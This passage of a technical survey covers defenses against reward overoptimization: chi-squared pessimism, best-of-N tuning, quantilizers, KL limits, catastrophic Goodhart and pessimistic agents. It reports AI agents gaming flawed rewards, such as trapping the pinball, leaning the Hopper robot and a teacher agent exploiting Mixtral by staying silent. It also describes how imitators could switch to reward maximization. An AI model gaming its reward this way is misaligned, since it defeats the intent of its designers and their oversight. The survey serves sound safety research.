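Huang and colleagues define this divergence as (C − 1)/2, where C is the average of π(y)/π_ref(y) over the answers that π gives. The ratio measures how many times more likely an answer is under π than under the reference policy. For example, if the reference policy answers a question correctly once in 25 tries, a policy that keeps only those correct answers makes each of them 25 times as likely, so C = 25. A large C means the reference policy covers the good answers poorly.

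Chi-squared divergence is a natural penalty because C limits how wrong the scores can be. Let ε² be the reward model's average squared error on the reference policy's answers. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average error on the answers of any policy is at most

√C × ε.

If ε is 0.1, a policy's scores can be off by 0.2 on average when C = 4 and by 0.5 when C = 25. Penalizing C is therefore a form of pessimism about the selection as a whole, and it doesn't require knowing which answers the reward model overrates.

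### What more samples can and can't do

Coverage limits every method that works from the reference policy's answers and the reward model's scores. Huang and colleagues prove that for any such method there is a case in which it falls short of a good policy by at least

¼ × √C × ε,

where C now belongs to the good policy and is at least 16. With C = 25 and ε = 0.1, the shortfall is 0.125 on a scale from 0 to 1. Drawing more candidates can't remove it, because the scores don't contain the missing information.

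Inference-time pessimism comes within a constant factor of this limit. Leaving out constants, its loss compared with the good policy is at most

√C × ε + βC + ε²/β.

Raising β increases the term βC, which is the loss from holding back good answers, and decreases the term ε²/β, which is the loss from trusting the scores. All three terms are equal when β = ε/√C. In the example, this gives β = 0.02, and the method needs on the order of 1/β = 50 candidates, multiplied by a logarithm and a constant.

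More samples don't hurt in the sense that the same lower bound on the true reward holds for every larger N. Huang and colleagues note that performance can still fall as N grows if it starts above that bound.

Best-of-N has no such floor. Its loss is at most about

C log(1/ε)/N + √N × ε.

The first term shrinks as N grows, because a larger pool is more likely to contain a good answer. The second term grows without limit, because the pool also becomes more likely to contain an overrated answer. At the best N, the total is about (Cε²)^(1/3). Cutting the reward model's error to a tenth would cut this loss to about a fifth, but it would cut the loss under inference-time pessimism to a tenth. Huang and colleagues prove that no choice of N gives best-of-N a better rate in general.

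Best-of-N with a well-chosen N is also nearly optimal when no answer's ratio π(y)/π_ref(y) is much larger than the average ratio. Questions with right and wrong answers meet this condition, because a policy that keeps only the correct answers raises all their probabilities by the same factor. The main experiments used such questions. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) proves that tuned best-of-N is also optimal when the goal is to win pairwise comparisons.

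### The experiments and the charge of excessive caution

Huang and colleagues compared the two methods on GSM8K, the MATH collection of advanced problems, and college mathematics and chemistry questions. They used four language models and four reward models. Best-of-N always used 8,192 candidates, while inference-time pessimism used whichever β worked best. The table shows the percentage change in Mistral-7B's accuracy relative to a single random answer, with the reward models listed from smallest to largest.

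| Reward model | GSM8K, pessimism | GSM8K, best-of-N | MATH, pessimism | MATH, best-of-N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OASST | +4 | −12 | +10 | −20 |
| Gemma-RM | +25 | +22 | +46 | +47 |
| Llama-RM | +57 | +58 | +130 | +133 |
| ArmoRM | +53 | +64 | +91 | +102 |

With the weakest reward model, best-of-N made the answers worse than random ones, and pessimism turned the loss into a small gain. With the strongest, best-of-N improved the answers, and pessimism made the improvement smaller. The results for all four language models show the same pattern. Pessimism had the higher average in 28 of 44 comparisons, best-of-N in 15, and one was a tie. With OASST, pessimism won 10 of 11 and tied the other, but with ArmoRM it won only 4 of 11. Many of the differences were not statistically significant.

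The comparison is biased toward pessimism because the researchers tuned β but not N. They report that best-of-N performed about as well as pessimism when N was properly tuned, as their theory predicts for questions with right and wrong answers. They expect pessimism to have a clearer advantage on finer measures, such as whether every step of a proof is correct, but have not tested this.

Yu and colleagues argue that inference-time pessimism is too conservative. It protects against the worst errors that a reward model with a given average error could make, while real reward models make more predictable errors, such as overrating long answers. Suppose the reference policy produces a brilliant answer once in 1,000 tries and the reward model recognizes it. Best-of-N with 5,000 candidates would return a brilliant answer more than 99% of the time. Inference-time pessimism with β = 0.2 would return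 one at most 0.6% of the time. Lowering β would raise that rate but also let more overrated answers through.

Huang and colleagues concede that their method may be overly conservative when the reward model already underestimates good answers. On one GSM8K problem they examined closely, ArmoRM's highest-scoring wrong answers scored below its highest-scoring right ones. Best-of-N with enough candidates would therefore always be correct on that problem, and limiting the selection could only do harm.

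The argument that caution is the better alternative is weaker than the argument against excessive conservatism. Yu and colleagues compared caution with chi-squared regularization on GSM8K. They report that caution resisted overoptimization better and that adding chi-squared regularization to it made little difference. But they made this comparison on only one dataset, which they had also used to train the penalty, and formatting may explain some of the result. Caution also does little against a harmful answer that looks ordinary, whereas the chi-squared limit still applies.

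### Chi-squared regularization in training

The same chi-squared divergence can limit how far training changes a model. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, argue that the widely used KL penalty is too weak for this. With rewards from 0 to 1 and β = 0.1, a chi-squared penalty lets training make an answer at most about 11 times as likely as before. A KL penalty with the same β allows a factor of up to e^10, or about 22,000, which is enough for a rare, overrated answer to become common.

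They apply the idea to direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on pairs of answers without a separate reward model. DPO treats

β log( π(y)/π_ref(y) )

as the model's implied reward for answer y, and adjusts the model until the preferred answer in each pair tends to have the higher implied reward. Huang and colleagues add the probability ratio itself:

β [ log( π(y)/π_ref(y) ) + π(y)/π_ref(y) ].

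This one-line change keeps the model much closer to the reference policy. If the data imply that an answer's reward should rise by 4.6β, DPO makes the answer 100 times as likely, while the new method, χPO, makes it only about 4 times as likely.

As with Jin and colleagues' pessimistic value iteration, the data need to cover only the good policy we want to match, whereas DPO may need data that cover every policy the model could represent. Overoptimization therefore results partly from the choice of algorithm, because a different algorithm can learn safely from the same data.

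The guarantee assumes that people's preferences come from a single reward scale, but preferences may be circular, with A preferred to B, B to C and C to A. Huang and colleagues prove that no algorithm can match their guarantee in general without that assumption, although a version of χPO that plays against itself works if the data cover more alternatives.

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan also use chi-squared divergence against reward hacking in *Correlated Proxies* (2024). They define reward hacking as occurring when estimated and true reward are correlated under the reference policy but no longer correlated under optimization.

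### Setting the strength of selection

Each method still requires choosing a parameter, which is N for best-of-N, λ for caution and β for inference-time pessimism. Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, show how to choose such a parameter using a sample of answers whose true rewards are known. They call the best setting the hacking threshold, because overoptimization begins beyond it.

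Their method, HedgeTune, first replaces each score with its percentile u among the reference policy's answers, from 0 for the lowest to 1 for the highest. Under best-of-N, the winner's percentile has the probability density N u^(N−1), which crowds toward 1 as N grows. If r(u) is the average true reward of answers at percentile u, the average true reward of the winner is

∫ r(u) N u^(N−1) du, with u running from 0 to 1.

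HedgeTune finds the N at which average true reward stops rising. In the paper's toy example, r(u) is proportional to u¹²(1 − u), so true reward is highest near the 92nd percentile and falls to zero at the very top. If the best answer has a true reward of 1, a single random answer averages 0.19. The average peaks at 0.68 with 12 or 13 candidates, then falls to 0.32 with 80 and 0.03 with 1,000.

The search is simple because, under fairly general conditions, the curve for best-of-N has at most one turning point. That point can also be a minimum. In a few of the experiments, true reward fell or stayed flat at first and improved only with many more candidates, so a developer who stopped at the first sign of decline would have stopped too soon.

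HedgeTune can also tune soft best-of-N, which draws N candidates and picks one at random with probability proportional to exp(k r̂(y)). A larger k favors high scores more. In one test, the researchers generated 60,000 summaries of a Reddit post and made the scores misleading only for the top 5%. With about 50 or more candidates, a well-chosen k improved their measure of true reward by about 10% over ordinary best-of-N. When they trained small reward models on another model's labels, the best k was sometimes zero, because any reliance on the scores made the answers worse.

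The method's main drawback is that it needs labels. Khalaf and colleagues suggest getting them from a stronger but more expensive model, but that model's mistakes would then affect the chosen setting. In their experiments with trained reward models, they had true rewards for 12,600 answers to each of 800 prompts, far more than people could label. The need for labels also grows with N, since the winner usually comes from about the top 1/N of the scores. For N = 512, a random sample of 10,000 labeled answers contains only about 20 from that range. Labeling more of the high-scoring answers would make better use of the same number of labels.

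Caution and inference-time pessimism reduce the need for tuning but don't remove it. On GSM8K, caution worked well with λ between 0.6 and 0.8, but on the two harder tests, results were best without the reward model, so a λ chosen using labels from one kind of task can be wrong for another. With inference-time pessimism, a wide range of β values reduced overoptimization in experiments, but avoiding it completely usually took tuning. Its advantage over best-of-N is that the developer can tune β once and then draw as many candidates as the budget allows.

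Tuning for the highest average true reward can also miss rare harm. If one selected answer in 1,000 is dangerous, a test on 1,000 selected answers has a 37% chance of including no dangerous answers. Even if one appears, it barely changes the average unless it is labeled as far worse than an ordinary mistake.

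## Quantilization and limits on departing from a trusted policy

A developer who can't label rare harms can still limit how often they happen by capping how much more likely selection can make any action. A quantilizer does this by ranking a reference policy's actions by estimated reward and picking at random from the top fraction q. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed it in a paper for a 2016 workshop. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced the work, gives the example of a system that has to make money on the stock market and might crash it because nobody told it not to. If the reference policy describes what a human trader would do, crashing the market is very unlikely, and it stays unlikely under a quantilizer.

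### The rule and its guarantee

Let π_ref(a) be the probability that the reference policy takes action a. The quantilizer goes down the list of actions from the highest estimated reward to the lowest, until the actions included have total probability q under the reference policy. It then takes each of those actions with probability π_ref(a)/q and never takes the others. The last action included may count only in part, so that the probabilities add up to 1. With q = 1 the quantilizer imitates the reference policy, and as q approaches 0 it takes the highest-scoring action that the reference policy might ever take.

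Now let c(a) be the harm that action a does, which can be zero but not negative. If P(a) is the probability that the quantilizer takes a, its expected harm is

Σ P(a) c(a) ≤ Σ (π_ref(a)/q) c(a) = (1/q) × the reference policy's expected harm.

The proof uses only the facts that no action becomes more than 1/q times as likely and that no harm is negative. So it holds for every harm, including those the designer never thought of and those that raise an action's score.

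Suppose an assistant's reference policy deletes the only copy of a family's photographs once in a million tasks. A 0.01-quantilizer will delete them at most once in 10,000 tasks, even if the reward model always ranks deletion first. Uncertainty penalties would miss this deletion because it is a familiar action. The quantilizer needs only the order of the scores and the ability to sample from the reference policy, so it doesn't require margins, an ensemble or a measure of unfamiliarity.

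In practice, a system could draw 1,000 candidates, keep the 100 with the highest scores and return one of those at random. An action with probability p appears 1,000p times on average, and each copy has at most a 1 in 100 chance of being returned. The action's final probability is therefore at most 10p, so the guarantee for q = 0.1 holds exactly even with a finite sample.

MIRI presents quantilization as a formal version of satisficing, or accepting any action that is good enough. A known objection to satisficing is that the agent could build an unrestrained maximizer to do the task, since that would also be good enough. A quantilizer could do this too, but it is at most 1/q times as likely to do so as the reference policy.

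### Why no other rule does better

Best-of-N has a similar limit because it can only pick an answer it has drawn, so best-of-10 makes no answer more than 10 times as likely as under the reference policy. The 0.1-quantilizer has the same limit, but its average pick ranks higher. When the reference policy's answers are ranked by estimated reward, the quantilizer's average pick is at the 95th percentile, compared with the 91st for best-of-10. Best-of-N needs 19 candidates to reach the 95th, which raises the limit to 19 times.

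Taylor proved that this advantage is general. Suppose a designer wants expected harm to be at most 1/q times the reference policy's, however harmful each action turns out to be. All the harm might come from a single action, so the probability of each action a can be at most π_ref(a)/q. A quantilizer gets the highest average score possible under that cap by giving the best-scoring actions as much probability as the cap allows.

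The guarantee depends on randomness. Carey (2019) points out in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* that a rule still selects a single action if it adds a bonus to each score for resembling human demonstrations and then picks the action with the highest total. When there are very many possible actions, people may almost never take that one, and its hidden harm can be arbitrarily large.

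### Choosing q

A smaller q raises the average score but loosens the limit on harm. Let k be the reference policy's expected hidden harm, meaning harm that the scores leave out. If the scores never underrate an action, the quantilizer's average true reward is at least

(average score of the top fraction q) − k/q.

The table shows this calculation for scores that follow a bell curve. All values are in standard deviations of the reference policy's scores, and k is 0.01.

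| q | Average score | Limit on hidden harm (k/q) | Guaranteed true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.01 | −0.01 |
| 0.1 | 1.75 | 0.10 | 1.65 |
| 0.03 | 2.27 | 0.33 | 1.93 |
| 0.01 | 2.67 | 1.00 | 1.67 |
| 0.001 | 3.37 | 10.00 | −6.63 |

Each tenfold cut in q adds less to the score than the one before but multiplies the possible harm by ten. The best q here is near 0.03. Finding it requires estimating k, which is hard for rare disasters. Underestimating k is worse than overestimating it. If k were really 0.1, the guarantee at q = 0.03 would fall to about −1.1, while at q = 0.1 it would still be 0.75.

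The guarantee can also hold but be useless. If the only way to score well is to do harm, every action in the top fraction is harmful, and only a q close to 1 helps. If harmless, high-scoring actions exist but are rare, a large q mixes them with mediocre ones, and a very small q may leave only harmful actions that score even higher. Picking at random among all actions with scores close to the maximum would exclude the mediocre ones, but the reference policy might almost never take any of those actions, so the cap would no longer hold.

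Carey worked out when another strategy offers a better guarantee. The answer depends on how far the true reward can differ from the score in each direction:

- If actions can be much worse than their scores but not much better, quantilizing gives the best guarantee.
- If hidden losses have a limit but hidden benefits do not, the best guarantee comes from either maximizing the score or imitating the reference policy. A film recommender may be like this, since a bad film wastes only an evening.
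- If both hidden losses and hidden benefits can be unlimited, only imitation has any guarantee.

The last result arises because unexpected benefits can hide how much harm the reference policy does. Suppose that 1% of the time it takes an action with a hidden harm of 1,000, and another 1% of the time it takes one with a hidden benefit of 1,000, so the two cancel out on average. If the harmful action is in the top tenth by score and the beneficial one is not, a 0.1-quantilizer takes the harmful action 10% of the time and never takes the other, for an average loss of 100. MIRI lists this as a known weakness of quantilizers, which do badly when ordinary actions tend to be either very good or very bad. Decisions with large and unpredictable long-term effects may fit that description.

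Quantilization also limits capability. If people succeed at a task half the time, picking from the top half of their attempts could succeed every time. If they succeed once in a trillion attempts, a quantilizer needs a q of about one in a trillion to succeed reliably, and the guarantee then allows up to a trillion times the reference policy's harm. The rule therefore suits tasks that call for very good human performance but offers little protection on tasks far beyond human ability.

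### The same rule in best-of-N sampling

Sriraman and Block arrived at the quantilizer by another route. They don't cite Taylor, and seem to have found the rule independently. They were looking for a version of best-of-N whose guarantee doesn't get worse as N grows, so they chose the policy π that maximizes

average estimated reward − R_max × Σ max(0, π(y) − M π_ref(y)),

where R_max is the highest possible reward and the lowest is 0. The sum adds up all the probability that π gives to answers beyond M times what the reference policy gives them. Moving probability past that point can gain at most R_max per unit, and it costs exactly R_max per unit, so it never pays. The best policy samples from the top 1/M of the reference policy's answers, which makes it a quantilizer with q = 1/M.

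They measure success by win rate, the chance that the chosen answer is better than a random answer from the reference policy, with ties counting half. Let ε be how often the reward model and the true reward disagree about which of two random answers is better. Compared with any good policy π*, and leaving out constants, the rule loses a win rate of at most

Σ max(0, π*(y) − M π_ref(y)) + Mε + 1/N.

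The first term is the loss from the cap, and it is zero if π* makes no answer more than M times as likely as the trusted policy does. The second is the loss from errors in the reward model's scores. If the reward model is wrong on 1% of pairs and M = 10, this term is 0.1. The third comes from using a finite sample, and it is 0.001 with 1,000 candidates. For ordinary best-of-N, the second term contains N in place of M, so drawing more candidates loosens the bound.

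Sriraman and Block also dispute the case for limiting selection with chi-squared divergence. They prove that for any factor, however large, there is a problem on which the chi-squared method loses that many times more win rate than the quantilizer, even when each uses its best setting. The earlier proof that the chi-squared method is near-optimal, from a paper Block also co-wrote, concerns average true reward, so the two results are consistent. Sriraman and Block argue that win rate is often the better measure because most reward models learn from comparisons that show which answer is better but not by how much.

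Win rate doesn't measure how much worse an answer is, which matters a great deal for harm. Two assistants could each beat the reference policy 99% of the time, but in the other 1% of cases, one might give a dull answer and the other instructions that get someone killed. Sriraman and Block prove that a small ε can't guarantee a small loss of average true reward. Their rule does still limit dangerous answers, because whatever its win rate, it makes no answer more than M times as likely as it is under the reference policy. This guarantee comes from Taylor's proof, not theirs.

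The choice between the two methods depends partly on which error is more concerning. In the earlier example with five equally common answers, the chi-squared method with β = 0.2 made the best answer three times as likely and averaged a score of 0.86. A quantilizer with the same maximum ratio returns that answer 60% of the time and the second-best answer 40%, for an average of 0.88. The quantilizer gets more reward for the same limit on the worst harm, but it concentrates probability more heavily on a few answers, so a reward model with a given average squared error can mislead it slightly more.

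### Why a KL limit gives less protection

Developers who train chatbots usually limit the KL divergence from the reference policy, not the probability ratio. KL divergence averages the logarithm of the ratio over the new policy's actions, so a huge increase in a rare action hardly affects it. Suppose training raises the chance of some disaster from one in a million to 1%. With natural logarithms, which give KL in units called nats, the cost is

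0.01 × log(0.01/0.000001) + 0.99 × log(0.99/0.999999) ≈ 0.08 nats.

The disaster has become 10,000 times as likely, yet the KL divergence is less than half the 0.19 nats of best-of-2 sampling, which can't make any outcome more than twice as likely. A 0.1-quantilizer has a KL divergence of 2.3 nats. Another policy with the same KL divergence could raise the probability of a one-in-a-million event to about 20%, while the quantilizer can raise it to at most one in 100,000.

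A KL limit does at least forbid any action that the reference policy would never take, because the ratio of the two policies' probabilities would be infinite. It also works better than a limit on total variation distance, which measures how much probability has moved from some actions to others. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, prove that under a total variation limit, only the actions with the highest estimated value become more likely. If those actions are dangerous, even a perfectly safe reference policy doesn't help.

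### When extreme errors are common

How much a KL limit allows also depends on how often the scores contain extreme errors. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, distinguish light-tailed errors, such as errors that follow a bell curve, from heavy-tailed errors, where the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential curve. They prove that if the reference policy's scores are heavy-tailed, then for any target average score and any KL limit above zero, some policy reaches the target within the limit.

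Suppose the reference policy's chance of scoring above t is 1/t³, so it scores above 1,000 once in a billion tries. A policy that does so 1% of the time raises the average score by about 15, with a KL divergence of 0.15 nats from the reference policy. The same rise requires less divergence if it comes from rarer, higher scores. A policy that scores above 100,000 just 0.01% of the time achieves it with only 0.002 nats.

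Such a policy is almost identical to the reference policy, so if the true reward is light-tailed, the average true reward hardly changes. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after the saying that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. "Catastrophic" here means that optimization achieves nothing, not that the policy causes a disaster. The proof shows that such policies exist, but whether training finds one depends on the algorithm. If the errors are light-tailed and unrelated to the true reward, true reward instead rises without limit as the KL penalty weakens.

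Kwa and colleagues also studied picking at random from all actions that score above a threshold, as a quantilizer does. A higher threshold corresponds to a smaller q. If the errors in the score are independent of the true reward and have much heavier tails than it does, the average true reward of those actions falls to the reference policy's average as the threshold rises. The limit on harm still holds for each q, but under these conditions a very small q makes the limit loose and adds almost no true reward.

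Light tails do not guarantee safety either. In one of their examples, true rewards follow a standard normal distribution. The scores are exact for very good and very bad actions but have errors with a standard deviation of 2 for mediocre ones. Although the scores are right on average at every level of quality, the very highest scores come almost entirely from mediocre actions, so selecting strongly enough for high scores brings the average true reward back to zero.

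To see whether real reward models have heavy tails, the researchers tested a 1.4-billion-parameter model and a 7-billion-parameter model called Starling. They used both to score 30,000 strings of random words and word fragments, and used Starling to score 16,000 texts written by a Llama chatbot. The scores looked light-tailed, except that Starling's scores for random strings were ambiguous. The researchers then searched for strings that Starling would overrate. The best one they found was so improbable that using it 1% of the time would add 13 nats of divergence from the trusted policy, while raising the average score by less than 0.03.

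Heavy-tailed errors therefore probably don't explain the overoptimization that Gao and colleagues measured. Kwa and colleagues suspect that a link between the errors and true quality caused it instead. The evidence is limited to two fairly small models and an incomplete search. Rewards from other sources may be heavy-tailed. Financial returns are, so an agent that trades stocks for profit would receive heavy-tailed rewards. Capping the rewards would solve the mathematical problem, but the agent would then have no reason to care about the size of a very large loss.

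### When the reference policy is unsafe

A quantilizer's safety depends on the reference policy it starts from. If that policy does harm 1% of the time and the harmful actions have the highest scores, a 0.01-quantilizer does harm every time. The designer can reduce this risk by raising q or by removing known harms from the reference policy. The guarantee covers each kind of harm separately, so the policy doesn't have to be good in every way. For example, a clumsy but honest assistant may be a fine reference policy for preventing fraud.

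A more difficult problem is that the reference policy is usually a model trained to imitate people, not the people themselves. Training penalizes the model heavily for ruling out something people do, but only lightly for allowing something they never do. Suppose the model gives a 0.1% chance to an action that no person would take. This error adds only 0.001 nats of KL divergence. A 0.01-quantilizer built on the model could take that action 10% of the time, although one built on the people themselves would never take it.

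Cohen and colleagues argue that the problem would remain even with an ideal imitator. Theirs is Bayesian: it considers every computer program that might describe the demonstrator, gives shorter programs more weight, and updates the weights as it observes more behavior. Their proof runs as follows:

1. For each program that fits the data, there is a variant that acts the same until some new kind of event happens and then switches to maximizing the estimated reward.
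2. If the event and the reward are simple to describe, the variant is only slightly longer, say by 20 bits. It starts with at least 2⁻²⁰, or about one millionth, of the original's weight.
3. Until the event happens, both make the same predictions, so no amount of data can separate them.
4. When the event happens, the imitator therefore gives the switch a chance of about one in a million, even if the demonstrator would never behave that way.

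A KL budget of 20 bits, or about 14 nats, lets an agent make that switch with certainty. More training data help very little, because simple events that have never happened before keep occurring. Cohen and colleagues compare this to self-driving cars, which still encounter unprecedented road conditions after training on enormous datasets. A ratio cap does better here. A 0.01-quantilizer would make the switch only about once in 10,000 times, provided it ranks whole courses of action and not single steps.

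Their experiment used Mixtral, an open-weight language model, as the reference policy. An agent played a teacher in a written conversation with a student, played by Mixtral, and earned more reward the more positive the student's replies were. An empty reply counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward. With a KL budget of 20 nats for the whole conversation, the agent learned to say nothing, which led the student to say nothing either. The first few silences used much of the budget. After that, Mixtral itself predicted more silence, so staying silent used almost none of the budget. With a budget of 10 nats, the agent did the same thing less consistently.

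A budget of 10 nats is enough to make something that happens in one of 22,000 conversations certain. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one real teacher in 22,000 would keep silent like that, so the agent had probably exploited behavior to which Mixtral assigned too high a probability. GPT-3.5, used as a judge, rated the original model's conversations above the 20-nat agent's 89% of the time. When the conversation was made longer with the same total budget, the silences did not become less frequent, and with 20 nats they became more frequent. A limit that looks strict per word can therefore still allow a large change in behavior over a whole conversation.

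The experiment supports only part of the theory. Mixtral is not an ideal Bayesian imitator, and the agent's behavior was simple, but not because it was optimal, which is the reason the theory gives. The harm was also mild, since the worst outcome was a rude teacher. The final results come from six training runs; the researchers discarded a seventh because the agent had learned too little.

Cohen and colleagues propose a pessimistic imitator as a remedy. It keeps a set of plausible models of the demonstrator and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them gives it. If one model gives two actions 30% and 70%, and another gives them 50% each, the imitator gives them 30% and 50% and asks a person for help the other 20% of the time. As long as the true demonstrator is in the set, no action gets more probability than the demonstrator would give it. A KL limit or ratio cap relative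 to the imitator is then at least as strict as the same limit relative to the demonstrator. But nobody knows how to compute such an imitator for a large model, and using an ensemble instead would bring back the danger that all the models share the same mistake.

### Repeated decisions

The cap applies to a single decision, and the caps multiply when a system makes several. If a 0.1-quantilizer makes five decisions, a particular sequence of actions can become 10⁵ (100,000) times as likely as under the reference policy. The same problem arises with a milder q. Suppose a system buys or sells one share every minute and its reference policy flips a fair coin. No single choice can become more than twice as likely, but after 20 minutes a particular pattern of trades can be about a million times as likely. A limit on each trade offers no protection if that pattern triggers a crash.

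One solution is to quantilize whole plans by drawing complete sequences of actions from the reference policy, ranking them and picking from the top tenth. The limit of 10 then covers the entire plan, but the agent becomes much less capable. In a plan of 100 independent steps, good and bad steps mostly average out, so the top tenth of plans are better than average by only 0.18 standard deviations per step. Quantilizing each step separately would gain 1.75 standard deviations per step but raise the limit to 10¹⁰⁰.

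The designer can avoid this choice if the total harm is the sum of the harms from separate decisions. Expected harm is then at most 1/q times the reference policy's, however many decisions there are. The bound extends to systems whose actions change their situation if the designer limits how much more time the system spends in any state than the reference policy would. For a known environment, standard optimization software can compute such a policy efficiently. But assuming that harms add up excludes harms that come from a combination of actions, each harmless alone, such as the pattern of trades.

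### Few experiments

Picking at random from the top tenth of a batch of a language model's answers takes a line of code, so for language models it is too pessimistic to call the quantilizer more of a theoretical tool than a practical design, as the online reference page *Quantilization* does. But Sriraman and Block's paper is purely theoretical, and the few experiments with quantilizers have used simple games and simulations.

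In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) studied an agent that sees a false reward in a few of the states it can reach. Their quantilizing agent visits every state, picks one at random from those with an observed reward at or above a threshold, and stays there. If at most one of 100 states has a false reward and at least ten have an observed reward of 0.9 or more, an agent with a threshold of 0.9 picks a state with a correct observed reward at least 90% of the time. Its average true reward is therefore at least 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 out of 1. In a small grid world, quantilizing agents earned a higher true reward than an ordinary reinforcement learning agent, though their results varied more.

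Carey ran the main experiments in three games with misleading scores. In Mountain Car, the score rewarded being far to the right instead of reaching the finish line. In Hopper, it rewarded a simulated robot for leaning forward instead of moving forward and staying up. In Video Pinball, a player could collect points forever by trapping the ball between two bumpers, which the true reward penalized. Carey trained the quantilizers to imitate only the best-scoring fraction of recorded human games.

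In all three games, agents trained to maximize the score exploited the flaw and earned less true reward than the quantilizers. In Hopper, the 0.01-quantilizer also did much better than an agent that imitated all the recordings, but quantilizers with a larger q did not clearly improve on imitation. In Mountain Car and Video Pinball, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation. Only Video Pinball met the conditions of Taylor's guarantee.

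A shortage of data may explain part of this. Carey had 380 recordings of Video Pinball, so a 0.01-quantilizer had only about four to learn from. A language model can produce thousands of candidates with little compute and would not have this problem. Carey's maximizing agents could also take actions that no person had taken in the recordings, so beating them is better evidence for staying close to human behavior than for picking from the top fraction.

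## Planning for the worst plausible case and asking for help

A quantilizer needs a trustworthy reference policy, and it gives little protection on tasks that people rarely succeed at. Another approach is to keep every reward function or world model (a model that predicts the results of actions) that is plausible given the evidence about what the designer wants and how the world works. The system then judges each plan by how well it does under the least favorable one. Taking the minimum over an ensemble is a rough version of this that uses a few trained models in place of all the plausible ones.

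### A reward function as evidence

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes a robot that has to reach a target. Its designer expects dirt paths and lawns, so the reward function favors short routes and discourages driving on grass. It leaves out lava, which the designer never considered. If the robot later encounters lava and follows the reward function literally, it may drive straight through.

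Inverse reward design treats the written reward function as evidence about the true one. It assumes that the designer probably wrote a function that made the robot behave well in the training environment:

probability of writing r̃ ∝ exp( β × average true reward of the behavior that r̃ causes in training ).

A larger β means a more skillful designer. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each possible true reward function, given the one the designer wrote. The training environment had no lava, so a penalty for lava would not have changed the robot's behavior there. The designer's reward function therefore provides no evidence about the true value of lava.

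The robot samples plausible reward functions, scores each path by its lowest reward under any of them, and picks the path with the highest score. Suppose reaching the target adds 20 points and each step subtracts 1. The direct route takes 5 steps, one of them on lava, and the detour takes 9.

| Value of stepping on lava | Direct route | Detour |
|---|---|---|
| −10 | 5 | 11 |
| 0 | 15 | 11 |
| +10 | 25 | 11 |
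| Average | 15 | 11 |
| Worst case | 5 | 11 |

A robot that plans for the worst case takes the detour, but one that maximized the average of several reward functions would cross the lava, because averaging them produces another reward function and discards the uncertainty.

As with an ensemble of reward models, the candidate functions need a common zero point, because adding a constant to one of them can change which gives the lowest reward. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore measured each path's reward relative to a reference. A very uncertain robot tends to stay put if the reference is its starting position. If the reference is typical behavior in training, the robot tends to keep to familiar terrain. This second option worked best in their preliminary tests.

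The main experiment used grid maps with 5% lava and measured how often the robot entered it, which is a more direct measure of harm than most experiments in this field use. The robot reliably avoided lava when it had a separate indicator for each kind of terrain. When it saw only 50 raw numbers per square and the designer had fitted the reward directly to those numbers, it avoided lava far more often than a literal planner did. All the methods did much worse when the reward relied on a classifier that recognized only dirt, grass and targets, partly because the classifier sometimes labeled lava as a target.

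Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that their robot would avoid a giant pot of gold for the same reason it avoids lava. The method also needs a set of candidate reward functions that includes a good approximation of the true one. They considered only weighted sums of features, which may be too simple for real tasks. They expect asking the designer follow-up questions to be essential.

### A pessimistic agent with a mentor

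The robot knew how the world worked and was uncertain only about the reward. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, define an agent that is uncertain about the world as well. It has a mentor, such as a person, who can choose an action on its behalf. At each step:

1. The agent updates the probability, or weight, of every world model in its set, using everything it has observed.
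2. It keeps the most probable models until their total weight exceeds a pessimism threshold β, such as 95%.
3. It finds the policy with the highest worst-case value, meaning the lowest expected reward under any of the kept models.
4. It draws one world model and one model of the mentor at random, according to their weights, and calculates how much reward the mentor would expect. If this exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random margin, or if that value is zero, the mentor chooses the action.

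Suppose there are three world models and two plans.

| World model | Weight | Value of familiar plan | Value of new plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| B | 26% | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| C | 4% | 0.5 | 0 |

With β = 0.95, the agent keeps A and B, which together cover 96%. The new plan's worst value is then 0.6, so the agent chooses it over the familiar one. With β = 0.97, the agent must also keep C, which lowers the new plan's worst value to 0, so it chooses the familiar plan.

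Cohen and Hutter prove two main theorems. Both assume that the set of world models includes the true one, that the agent's models of the mentor include the mentor's real policy, and that real rewards never fall below some small positive number. According to the performance theorem, the agent eventually gets at least as much reward as the mentor would, and the probability that it asks for help approaches zero. The agent may do better than the mentor. For example, if the mentor chooses between heads and tails by flipping a fair coin, and heads gives twice the reward, the agent learns to choose heads more than half the time.

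The safety theorem concerns any event E that has never happened and that a computer could recognize within certain limits on time and memory. The probability that the agent ever causes E for the first time, without the mentor choosing the action, is at most

(1 − β) / (c × w).

Here w is the initial weight of the true world model, and c is the relative weight of a variant that the proof constructs:

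1. The variant makes the same predictions as the true model until E happens, and then predicts a reward of zero forever.
2. Until E happens, no observation can separate the two models, so the variant keeps c times the true model's weight.
3. If β is high enough, the variant stays among the kept models, and any plan that would immediately cause E has a worst-case value of zero.
4. The agent therefore chooses something else, or lets the mentor choose if every plan has a worst-case value of zero.

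These variants protect against disaster here, although similar ones make a learned imitator unsafe as a reference policy. The designer doesn't have to describe E, and the mentor only has to act safely, not recognize other people's dangerous plans. However, the theorem doesn't protect against a harm that has already happened once. It also applies to good events, so a sufficiently pessimistic agent would be as unlikely to make the first cure for a disease as to cause the first disaster of its kind.

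Strong protection also requires extreme pessimism. Suppose the variant has a millionth of the true model's weight, and training under the mentor has raised the true model's weight to 10%. Guaranteeing a risk of at most 1% means setting β = 0.999999999. The agent can then ignore only a billionth of the total weight, so it has to guard against many far-fetched dangers.

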